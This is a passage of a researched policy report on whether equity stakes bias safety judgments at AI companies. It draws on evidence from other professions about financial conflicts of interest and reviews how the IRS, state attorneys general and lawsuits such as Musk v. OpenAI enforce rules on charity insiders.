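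OpenAI employees objected to a well-funded campaign against regulation, though many of them should have welcomed it if they cared only about the value of their stock. This counts somewhat against the *Harvard Law Review*'s argument that staff with large stakes want much the same things as investors. But it was an easy test, because no single donation was likely to move OpenAI's valuation, and the $200,000 that the employees pooled was less than 1 percent of what Brockman had already given. There is also no documented evidence that equity played a part in this episode, which was about political spending rather than whether a model was safe.

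The Pacing the Frontier petition, which concerns how fast companies develop the most advanced AI, bears more closely on employees' money. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. The signers presumably held stock, and they supported something that could lower its value. But they were a minority of a workforce of several thousand, and signing a petition for the whole industry to slow down does not require an employee to accept that her own company will slow down first.

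### Delays that cost shareholders money

A postponed release is a better test of a company's willingness to lose money. Anthropic has said that it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to test it further and partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Nearly everyone at Anthropic held equity at the time, so the founders and staff probably gave up a great deal of money.

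The people who decided to wait did not know how much revenue it would cost them, because nobody had yet sold a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. The cost became clear only after a competitor went ahead. People making a similar decision today would have a revenue forecast.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Its staff and investors already had capped stakes by then. Employees told the *Washington Post* that for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the company squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. Staff held equity on both occasions, so equity alone cannot explain the difference. Competition is a likelier cause, because OpenAI had strong rivals by 2024.

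The three later delays described above also show that companies whose employees hold equity sometimes wait. OpenAI's safety committee requested two of them, and Anthropic paused training in the third to improve its security. These cases don't show whether the companies waited long enough. The public record also probably makes companies look more cautious than they are, because they have good reason to publicize the delays they chose and none to publicize those they rejected.

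### The missing comparison

Almost everyone in these disputes held equity, expected it or had just given it up, so there is no similar group without equity to compare them with. OpenAI before March 2019, when its staff had no stakes, offers only a limited comparison. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of fears about misuse, and released it only in November. But GPT-2 was not a product, and holding it back cost nobody much money. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-4, its size, its funding and the competition it faced had changed, as well as how it paid its staff.

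Equity's effect on people who stay silent is harder to judge, because the press reports on those who resign, sign or leak. An evaluator who interpreted an unclear test result optimistically leaves no trace, and neither does one who kept a worry to herself until her shares vested. If Coxon had waited two months, he would have looked like a contented employee during that time. If equity silenced nearly everyone who was worried, outsiders would see a few dramatic departures and otherwise calm. They would see the same if equity had no effect and few people were worried, so counting protests cannot distinguish the two cases.

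A researcher could look for an effect of stock on safety judgments by giving OpenAI's own evaluators and METR's staff, who hold no OpenAI stock, the same evidence about the same model and comparing their conclusions. People who choose to work at METR may already be more worried about AI, which would make the stock's effect look larger than it is. Access is also a practical obstacle. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to Nolan, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, in for six days.

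Anthropic's lock-up will provide another test. Most of its staff will be free to sell their vested shares by May 17, 2027. If worried employees have been staying quiet because of their stock, resignations and public criticism should increase after that date, although newly rich employees also leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

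## What other professions show about financial stakes and judgment

Until someone compares AI evaluators who own stock with evaluators who don't, the closest measurements come from other jobs. Researchers have studied employees who might report accounting fraud, chief executives who answer for product safety, doctors who advise drug regulators, and auditors who check companies' books. Most of this work compares people or companies with larger and smaller stakes, which can mislead because stakes aren't assigned at random. A board decides whom to pay in options, and a doctor chooses which drug company to advise.

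### Staff options and silence about fraud

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misstate their accounts use stock options to discourage ordinary employees from reporting the misstatements. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee who exposes it makes her own options less valuable.

A study described by Cydney Posner (2016), who writes about securities law, examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. While they were misreporting, the companies granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent in a control group. Their grants had averaged 2.17 percent beforehand and fell to 1.67 percent once the misreporting became public. Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37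 percent, compared with 2.44 percent where nobody did. Employees' total option holdings were 3.47 percent of the company where someone blew the whistle and 6.14 percent where nobody did.

Call and colleagues described their evidence that stock options buy employees' silence about fraud as "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone stayed quiet. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. Options are an expensive way to buy silence when most recipients know nothing about the fraud. Companies whose employees believe in them may both grant more options and have fewer employees who suspect fraud. The sample includes only companies that shareholders sued, so it omits any fraud that employees kept hidden.

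Anthropic's staff options alone cover roughly 10 percent of the company, based on its valuation at listing, which is more than the average holding at companies where nobody blew the whistle. Since August 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has offered people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. But an evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no violation to report, and so no reward to weigh against her stock.

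Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that earnings management, the practice of steering reported profits toward a target, increased with ordinary employees' options. Companies did this through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending late in the year, rather than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. Shortening a safety test to meet a launch date is closer to this behavior than to fraud, because both can look like ordinary management decisions.

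*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 participants that varied whether a person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were worth exercising at the current share price. Participants whose options were about to vest were more willing to report fraud when the options were valuable, while those who had longer to wait were more willing when the options were worthless.

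This result doesn't fit the simple theory that people keep quiet until their shares vest. Someone with valuable options about to vest may want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. But half of the employees who held options said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering fraud, which would be illegal insider trading, so some may have planned to sell first and report afterward. The result is weak evidence, since the participants only stated what they would do and the paper is a draft under substantial revision.

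In an experiment, Rose, Brink and Norman found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. If the same is true at Anthropic, many new critics may not come forward when the lock-up ends in 2027, even if stock had been keeping employees quiet.

### Chief executives' options and unsafe products

Boards often pay chief executives in options because they expect executives to be too cautious without them. In a university article, Gilroy (2015) explained that a chief executive whose risky project fails can lose their job and reputation. The article was about *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), a study that tested whether options also make chief executives less careful about product safety.

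According to the consumer group Public Citizen, Wowak and colleagues studied companies with at least $10 million in sales and in assets, in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates closely. They measured options as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay, averaged over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to recall a product and recalled more products. According to Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a later recall by 35 percent. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10 percent chance of a recall would then have a 13.5 percent chance.

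The researchers did not assign pay at random, so other factors may explain the link. For example, a company that launches many new products may both want a bolder chief executive and have more products to recall. Options encourage risk more than shares do, and the options of Anthropic's staff behave almost like shares, so the effect should be weaker at Anthropic. The effect was also weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer, according to a summary by NC State University, and founders run both Anthropic and OpenAI.

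A change in accounting rules provides better evidence, because it altered pay for reasons unrelated to any one company's safety record. From 2005, American companies had to record stock options as an expense, and many cut back on them. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) used this change to study breaches of labor law and of health and safety rules. Their sample covered 1,916 US companies between 2000 and 2018, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much chief executives' pay gained from swings in the share price was associated with 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties. Likely causes included cuts to safety spending and heavier workloads for employees. *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported that violations became less frequent and less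 severe after the rule took effect.

Financial pressure may affect managers' judgment even when they don't have a large personal stake. ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, reported research from the University of Texas at Dallas that linked pressure to meet investors' earnings expectations with 10 to 15 percent more employee injuries. Anthropic has been under this kind of pressure since it listed, and OpenAI will be if it goes public.

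### Staff owners have fewer accidents

In contrast, *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025), published in *Management Science*, found that options for ordinary employees reduced injury rates. The study relied partly on comparing injuries before and after the same accounting change, which required companies to expense their options. The effect was larger where employees could easily change employers, and where each of them could more easily leave the work to others. Options probably reduce injuries by keeping experienced people from leaving and encouraging them to cooperate.

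*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* describes supplementary tests that ruled out reduced whistleblowing about safety as the explanation for its results. These tests address the concern that staff with options might report fewer accidents to protect the share price.

Palis and Kruse (2024), in *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, matched official US injury records from 2016 to 2019 with data on 3,166 companies that had employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), under which a company sets aside shares for its staff as a group. After adjusting for industry, size, unionization and other differences, they found that workplaces with a plan had 9 to 13 percent fewer injuries and illnesses than the average of 4.87 per 100 full-time workers a year. Among 374 companies that adopted a plan during the period, the rate fell significantly in the second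 year.

These results are preliminary, and five large retailers, including Walmart and Target, made up 44 percent of the workplaces with plans. Employers also file the injury records themselves. Still, the two studies found results in the same direction using different data and examining different kinds of ownership.

Stock ownership probably affects workers and chief executives differently because workers are more likely to be hurt in an accident. A warehouse worker who owns stock has both a financial and a physical reason to avoid accidents, while a chief executive who cuts the safety budget is rarely in the warehouse. An AI evaluator's exposure is closer to the chief executive's, because an accident short of a global catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

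The effect on retention may carry over better to AI companies, which compete hard for the same few researchers. An evaluator who has tested five generations of models will probably notice things that a new evaluator misses. This supports Carlsmith's worry about safety staff giving up equity for nothing in return.

### Drug advisers with company ties

The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and some of the experts have financial ties to the companies concerned. Their position is quite similar to an AI evaluator's, because they study technical evidence about a product's safety and benefits, and their votes are advice that the agency can reject.

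*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial interests, those with an interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on an advisory board only for that company had almost five times the odds. Members with interests in both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none.

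The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converted the odds into probabilities. Members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the company, compared with 63 percent for those with an interest in that company alone and 84 percent for those on its advisory board alone.

About a quarter of the reported interests included an ownership stake, but the published abstract gives no separate result for ownership. AJMC, a health care journal, reported that Pham-Kanter grouped ownership with advisory roles at a later conference and said that the chance of a favorable vote rose from 50 to 85 percent. So it is unclear how much of the effect came from shares and how much from advisory work, which also involves meetings, friendships and a sense of being on the company's side. The company may also have recruited advisers who already thought well of its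 drugs.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 study of FDA committees in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, found a relationship between certain conflicts and voting. A coauthor, testifying for the advocacy group CSPI (2024), called that relationship "small". Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link when they used the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec also found that expertise explained votes better than money did, and that average expertise dropped sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts.

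In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. The evidence on whether conflicts changed committee members' votes was mixed, with some studies finding no significant link. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. This may be because committee members have to examine the data, hear opposing arguments and vote beside colleagues, while speakers only give an opinion. Companies might also encourage people who like their drugs to speak.

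If that is right, the process around an evaluator matters as much as her stock. But on the drug committees, an average of only 13 percent of members had an interest in a company whose product was under review, while nearly everyone inside an AI company has a financial stake in it.

Suppose five evaluators vote on whether to release a model, and each has a 52 percent chance of favoring release, the same as the average drug adviser's chance of a favorable vote. If they vote independently, a majority will favor release about 54 percent of the time. If all five have a stake that raises each person's chance by 11 points, to 63 percent, the chance of a majority for release rises by 19 points, to about 73 percent. One conflicted member would therefore matter much less than a conflicted panel, though the calculation is only a rough guide because evaluators who discuss the evidence first won't vote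 independently.

### Tests that the manufacturer pays for

AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own models, much as drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. The medical research network Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. The sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

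Poor technique did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials scored about the same on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means concealing from participants or researchers who receives the treatment. Sponsors can influence a trial in ways these checks miss, such as by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an older one. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success, which would produce a gap without any bias.

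The findings on results and conclusions may apply best to AI companies' safety reports. In six papers, sponsored trials were less likely than independent trials to reach conclusions that matched their results. A company could therefore run an honest test and still write a flattering summary of it. Readers of a safety report would benefit from looking at the scores before the paragraph that interprets them.

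Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared how often sponsored and independent trials reported favorable results on side effects. Sponsored trials were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to do so, but this estimate was very uncertain. The data were compatible with anything from a third less likely to almost three times as likely, and Cochrane rated the evidence as very low quality. The review therefore provides little evidence on whether sponsors find less danger, the question closest to an AI safety judgment. A 2018 journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, used the same searches, which ended in 2015.

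An employee's stake differs from a sponsor's interest, so evidence about researchers' personal financial ties is the closer comparison. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on software that processes human language, cites such evidence from medicine. Ahn and colleagues found in 2017 that randomized trials were more likely to report positive results when the lead investigator had financial ties to a company. The study also cites a 2007 analysis of nutrition research, which found that studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions.

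Research on AI policy has the same kinds of ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article calling for more evidence before strict AI regulation had seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The affiliations don't prove that money shaped the argument, since twelve other people signed the same text.

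*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes another problem: technology companies produce and control much of the data researchers would need to study their products. A skeptical doctor can organize another trial of an approved drug, but someone who doubts an AI company's internal test results often cannot repeat the tests without the company's help.

### Taking a side and then trying to be fair

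Experiments avoid the problem that people choose their own conflicts of interest, because researchers assign the conflicts at random. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three such experiments.

The first study tested 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the company's group approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for those in the investor's group. The company's group also leaned toward more favorable valuations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form's title included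 the words "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

The second experiment tested the effect of money. In groups of four, participants played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over a fictional company that independent experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their side, the agents estimated the company's value for the experimenter alone, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of the experts' figure. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

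The agents knew that their roles had affected their estimates but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by about $0.1 million. Together, they attributed about $1 million of a nearly $8 million gap to bias.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others could hope for future business from their client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from bias, were biased. In the third experiment, everyone received a fixed fee, and the gap between the two sides was again large ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). The gap did not vary significantly with how well the agents knew their clients, and even agents who never met their clients were biased.

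Moore and colleagues suggested that once people have argued for one side, the reasons in its favor come to mind more easily. They also thought people might correct for money more easily than for loyalty, because they recognize money as a motive. This supports the view of the Anthropic employee who thought his social circle and secure job biased him more than his equity did. Paying evaluators in cash would remove their equity stake, but they would still work for the company whose product they judge.

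The finding that pay made no difference is weaker than it looks. The second experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agents on performance pay also earned only 50 cents for each $1 million improvement in the price. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that participants didn't risk a lawsuit or a ruined reputation for getting it wrong, and that these risks might make professionals more careful.

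Doctors are about as bad as the experiment's agents at judging their own bias. The Incidental Economist described a survey in which only 5 percent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. In another study, 85 percent of the doctors interviewed about free trips to drug company symposia said the trips would not influence their use of the drugs, but their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled. Some may have learned something useful at the symposia, but they had not predicted the change.

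### How similar the situations are to AI companies

| Situation | Size of the stake | How often people decide | Whether errors come to light | Whether the person shares the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who might report fraud | Options averaging 3 to 6 percent of the company, spread across the staff | They can speak up at any time | Often, but the sample includes only companies that shareholders sued | Partly, through their jobs and savings |
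| Chief executives and recalls | Often a large part of their pay | Constantly | Usually, through recalls | Rarely |
| Staff owners and injuries | Options or shares in a staff plan | Every working day | Quickly, as injuries | Yes |
| Drug advisers | Fees, advisory posts or shares | A few votes a year or fewer | Sometimes, years later | Only if they or their families take the drug |
| Agents in the experiment | A few dollars | Once | Immediately, to the experimenter | No |
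| AI evaluators at Anthropic | About $44 million on average, before tax | With every new model | Perhaps not until someone misuses the model | In a global catastrophe, but not in most smaller disasters |

Studies have found bias even when stakes were small, and the agents in the experiment were biased with no stake at all. A $44 million stake doesn't necessarily produce an enormous bias, because people may respond more to having a side than to the amount. If so, evaluators with $1 million and $100 million at stake would be similarly biased. The recall study found that the proportion of pay in options mattered, which suggests that size has some effect, at least among chief executives. None of these studies involved ordinary employees with sums close to those at Anthropic.

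People who make the same kind of decision repeatedly can learn to correct their mistakes, but only if they find out about them. A safety manager sees last year's injuries, and a company that sells a faulty device may have to recall it. An AI evaluator who wrongly clears a model may not learn for years, if ever, that someone used it to plan a crime. Among the auditors studied, those with long careers were no less biased than beginners, perhaps because auditors seldom learn that an account they approved was wrong.

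Staff ownership has shown good results in the setting least like an AI company, where accidents injure the owners themselves and are easy to count. The drug committees are a closer match for the evaluator's work, and the studies of chief executives are a closer match for the decisions of Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, although Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI. In these closer matches, the measured effects of financial stakes are mostly modest and sometimes absent. A modest bias could still decide whether a model is released when the evidence is nearly balanced, particularly if everyone on the panel leans the same way.

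## Who can enforce the conflict rules, and how often they do

Biases like those measured in other professions would matter less if an outsider regularly caught them. In the United States, the IRS, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and securities regulators can each enforce some of the rules on insiders' finances, but they look for different things and most seldom act.

### What a charity has to tell the IRS

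Most large charities file a public Form 990 every year. The form lists what directors, officers and the best-paid staff earned, including pay from a subsidiary. The charity also reports whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and monitors compliance. An attachment, Schedule L, covers loans, grants and business deals between the charity and its insiders. A charity generally has to list a deal with an insider, or with the insider's family or company, once the year's payments pass $100,000.

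Charities must also report on Schedule L any excess benefit they have given an insider. The National Rifle Association disclosed in its return for 2019 that its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had repaid almost $300,000 in travel costs. But the charity fills in the form itself, and a board that sees nothing wrong with a deal will not report it as an excess benefit. The form also doesn't generally ask directors to list their shares in a company the charity controls.

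Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a charity, though tax secrecy law prevents the agency from telling the complainant the outcome. A whistleblower can earn 15 to 30 percent of what the IRS collects if more than $2 million is in dispute. An employee who knew that a charity's director had bought a $10 million stake for $2 million would therefore have a financial reason to report it.

### How often the IRS looks

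The IRS examined 666 Form 990-series returns in fiscal year 2024, down from 1,020 the year before, according to MinistryWatch, which reports on Christian charities. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) found that these examinations rose by 33 percent in fiscal 2025, which would bring them to about 890. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, according to the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS (TIGTA, *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division*, 2026). The agency therefore examined roughly one return in 1,700.

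The rise that Fox Rothschild called extraordinary followed a long decline. The firm's yearly percentages, multiplied together, imply that the IRS examined only about a third as many of these returns in 2025 as in 2016. Examinations were already rare before 2016. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the IRS had examined about 0.7 percent of exempt organizations' returns in 2013, a lower rate than for individuals or corporations. That figure covered more kinds of return, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate of one in 1,700.

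If the IRS chose returns at random, the director who underpaid by $8 million would have about a 0.06 percent chance of facing the 25 percent tax of $2 million, for an expected cost of about $1,200. The IRS doesn't choose at random, and a charity holding over $160 billion in stock is much more likely to attract its attention than a food bank. For a typical charity, though, the tax probably deters insiders mainly because their lawyers and accountants warn them about it.

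The IRS seldom revokes a charity's exemption after an examination. TIGTA counted 94 such revocations in 2021, 141 in 2023 and 44 in fiscal 2025, out of about 1.9 million exempt organizations. In 2025 the IRS also revoked 56,932 exemptions automatically, because the organizations had filed nothing for three years.

### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

The IRS division that oversees charities, pension plans and government bodies grew from 1,558 employees in fiscal 2021 to 2,171 in fiscal 2025, helped by extra money from Congress. The division's office for exempt organizations grew from 550 to 868. Its managers told the inspector general that examinations rose in 2025 because of the new staff.

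Between January 2025 and January 2026, 723 employees, about 32 percent of the division, left through resignation offers and similar programs. Most were still on the payroll in fiscal 2025, so the figure of 2,171 includes them. Subtracting them leaves about 1,450 people, fewer than in 2021. A government shutdown in October 2025 also halted most IRS work for 24 business days. Compliance checks, which are reviews that stop short of an audit, had already fallen by 65 percent in four years, and TIGTA reported that four employees would handle the rest.

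The recent rise in audits may also have little to do with insiders' finances. Fox Rothschild wrote that the administration's public statements had shifted from educational institutions to left-leaning groups and organizations formed by its political adversaries. Young (2026), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*, linked the tougher enforcement climate to the administration's fight with Harvard and noted that penalties had risen along with audits. If the IRS chooses its targets for political reasons, it could examine more charities and still miss most of those whose insiders enrich themselves. The added audits might also lead directors of honest charities to keep more careful records.

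### Taxes on insiders, and a case the IRS lost

TIGTA's review gives no separate figure for section 4958 taxes. The most detailed count comes from a project on executive pay that the IRS began in 2004 and described in IRS (2007). The agency wrote to 1,223 public charities and then examined 782 charities and private foundations, according to Mondaq. It assessed $21 million in excise taxes on 40 executives, or about $525,000 each, according to the law firm MSK's alert *IRS Provides Audit Results for Executive Pay by 501(c)(3)s* (2007).

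Even if each of the 40 worked for a different organization, only about 5 percent of the examinations led to a tax on an insider. Some of the $21 million may have been for self-dealing at private foundations, which a different section covers. Either most of the organizations paid their executives reasonably, or the examiners couldn't prove otherwise. Inspectors later pointed to problems with detection in an audit that a member of Congress had requested, "Obstacles Exist in Detecting Noncompliance of Tax-Exempt Organizations" (Tax Notes, *TIGTA Finds Weaknesses in Exempt Org Examination Procedures*, 2021).

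After the IRS finds a suspicious deal, it must also calculate the excess benefit. It failed to do this in the home health dispute, *Caracci v. Commissioner*, the first section 4958 case to reach a court. The Caracci family ran three tax-exempt agencies in Mississippi. In October 1995 the agencies transferred their assets to ordinary companies that the family owned, which took on the agencies' debts but paid nothing more. Congress passed section 4958 in 1996 but applied it to deals from September 1995. The IRS put the excess at $18.5 million but billed the family and their companies about $250 million in total, because it charged several of them the full 25 and 200 percent taxes.

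The agencies had consistently lost money. Nearly all their income came from Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, which reimbursed their costs without allowing a profit. In 2002 the Tax Court nevertheless found an excess of about $5.2 million, based on the sale prices and share prices of other home health companies. The Fifth Circuit reversed in 2006, and the family owed nothing. It held that such comparisons were the wrong way to value agencies that couldn't make a profit, and it accepted the valuation by the family's appraiser, who had found that the debts exceeded the assets.

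OpenAI stock would be easier to value than a loss-making nursing business. Tender offers and funding rounds already give examiners recent prices, and after a listing they could look up the daily price. An executive's work would be harder to value, because few people have run a company like OpenAI and their pay varies widely.

### The New York case against the NRA

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can demand records and sue directors. A court can then remove insiders, order them to repay money, or dissolve the charity. Unlike the IRS, an attorney general can recover the money for the charity itself, not just collect a tax for the government.

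The NRA incorporated in New York in 1871, so that state's attorney general, Letitia James, oversees its finances. She began an investigation in 2019, after press reports about lavish spending, and sued in August 2020. She accused LaPierre and other executives of using the organization's money for private flights, holidays and favoured contractors. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021, but a judge dismissed the filing that May as an improper attempt to gain an advantage over New York. In 2022 another judge refused to consider James's request to dissolve the NRA.

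In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million and owed the remaining $4.35 million. The jury also ordered Wilson Phillips, the former finance chief, to pay $2 million. In July 2024 the judge barred LaPierre, who had resigned shortly before the trial, from any paid position at the NRA for ten years, but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

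James had called the NRA a terrorist organization while running for office, and the NRA described the case as political. The jury's findings suggest that the complaint was well founded whatever her motives, but an elected official chooses which charities to pursue. The case took nearly five years from investigation to verdict, even though it was based on invoices, flight records and contracts. A lawsuit over why a director voted to release an AI model would have much less evidence to draw on.

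### California and Delaware's power over OpenAI

When OpenAI proposed its current structure, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that their authority extended only to the charity's board, so they could not protect the mission inside the company if the charity could not control it. The group also argued that replacing the company's directors might achieve little, because a new director would have the same legal duty to balance profit against purpose and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

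The October 2025 agreements addressed part of this criticism by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI signed the California agreement, so the state can presumably sue if the company breaks it. On other issues the problem remains, because an attorney general has no general power to correct how the directors balance interests.

The clearest public sign of state action since then comes from Aguilar and Bracy, who lead advocacy groups that oppose the restructuring. In July 2026 they wrote that California's attorney general, replying to their public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. An agency may mention an investigation in such a reply to explain why it is withholding documents, so the confirmation shows little about the investigation's progress or its subject, which may not concern anyone's finances.

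The attorneys general may exert much of their influence without suing. OpenAI needed both states not to object to its restructuring, so it accepted conditions. It would be in a similar position if it wanted to change the agreement before a stock market listing. The attorneys general have the most leverage when the company wants something from them, and much less once it has it. However, California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, far longer than a private plaintiff has.

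### Why donors and the public can rarely sue

A court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, a recognized legal interest in the outcome. For a long time in California, only the attorney general could sue over misuse of a charity's assets. Judges worried that charities would spend their money fighting lawsuits from people who merely disliked their decisions.

The California Supreme Court relaxed the rule in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, when it allowed people with a special interest in a charity, such as trustees, to sue. In 2005, a court extended this to a donor who had endowed a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would go elsewhere if the university didn't meet the terms. Someone who gives $100 to a charity's general funds sets no such condition and would almost certainly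 lack standing, as would a member of the public who feared the charity's products.

In the 1964 case, a minority of a college's trustees sued the majority. If California courts applied the same reasoning to the OpenAI Foundation, a single director could sue colleagues for neglecting the mission. That power may be useful to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who have no vote at the company.

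### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a profit-making business.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Elon Musk could sue OpenAI. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go ahead in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled that Musk had standing as a donor who claimed to have given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had standing even though he gave through donor-advised funds, which legally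 own the money and only take the donor's advice. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached those conditions.

Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began in late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. One of his experts traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable side, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

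On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so it was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit partnership it had announced in 2019. Musk replied that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, and the jurors did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

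Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult. In July she appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and for any claims without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the antitrust claims would get far. In late November, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and drawing on Reuters, still reported the May defeat as the result. It also reported that a separate antitrust case by Musk's companies against OpenAI in Texas would go to trial in March 2027.

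The time limit for suing makes a gradual change hard to challenge. OpenAI's staff and investors gained their stakes in steps over several years, and OpenAI announced many of them. A donor may have little harm to show after the first step, and may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious.

Musk also runs a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and a donor without a rival business might never have paid for three weeks of trial. Musk's motives show what kind of plaintiff tends to sue under these rules, though they don't affect whether his claims were true.

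The case did reveal documents that no regulator had published. In 2017, while the founders were debating whether to set up a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He later wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Other entries show he also thought it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk. The notes are still rare direct evidence that a founder had his own wealth in mind while deciding on the structure of a charity.

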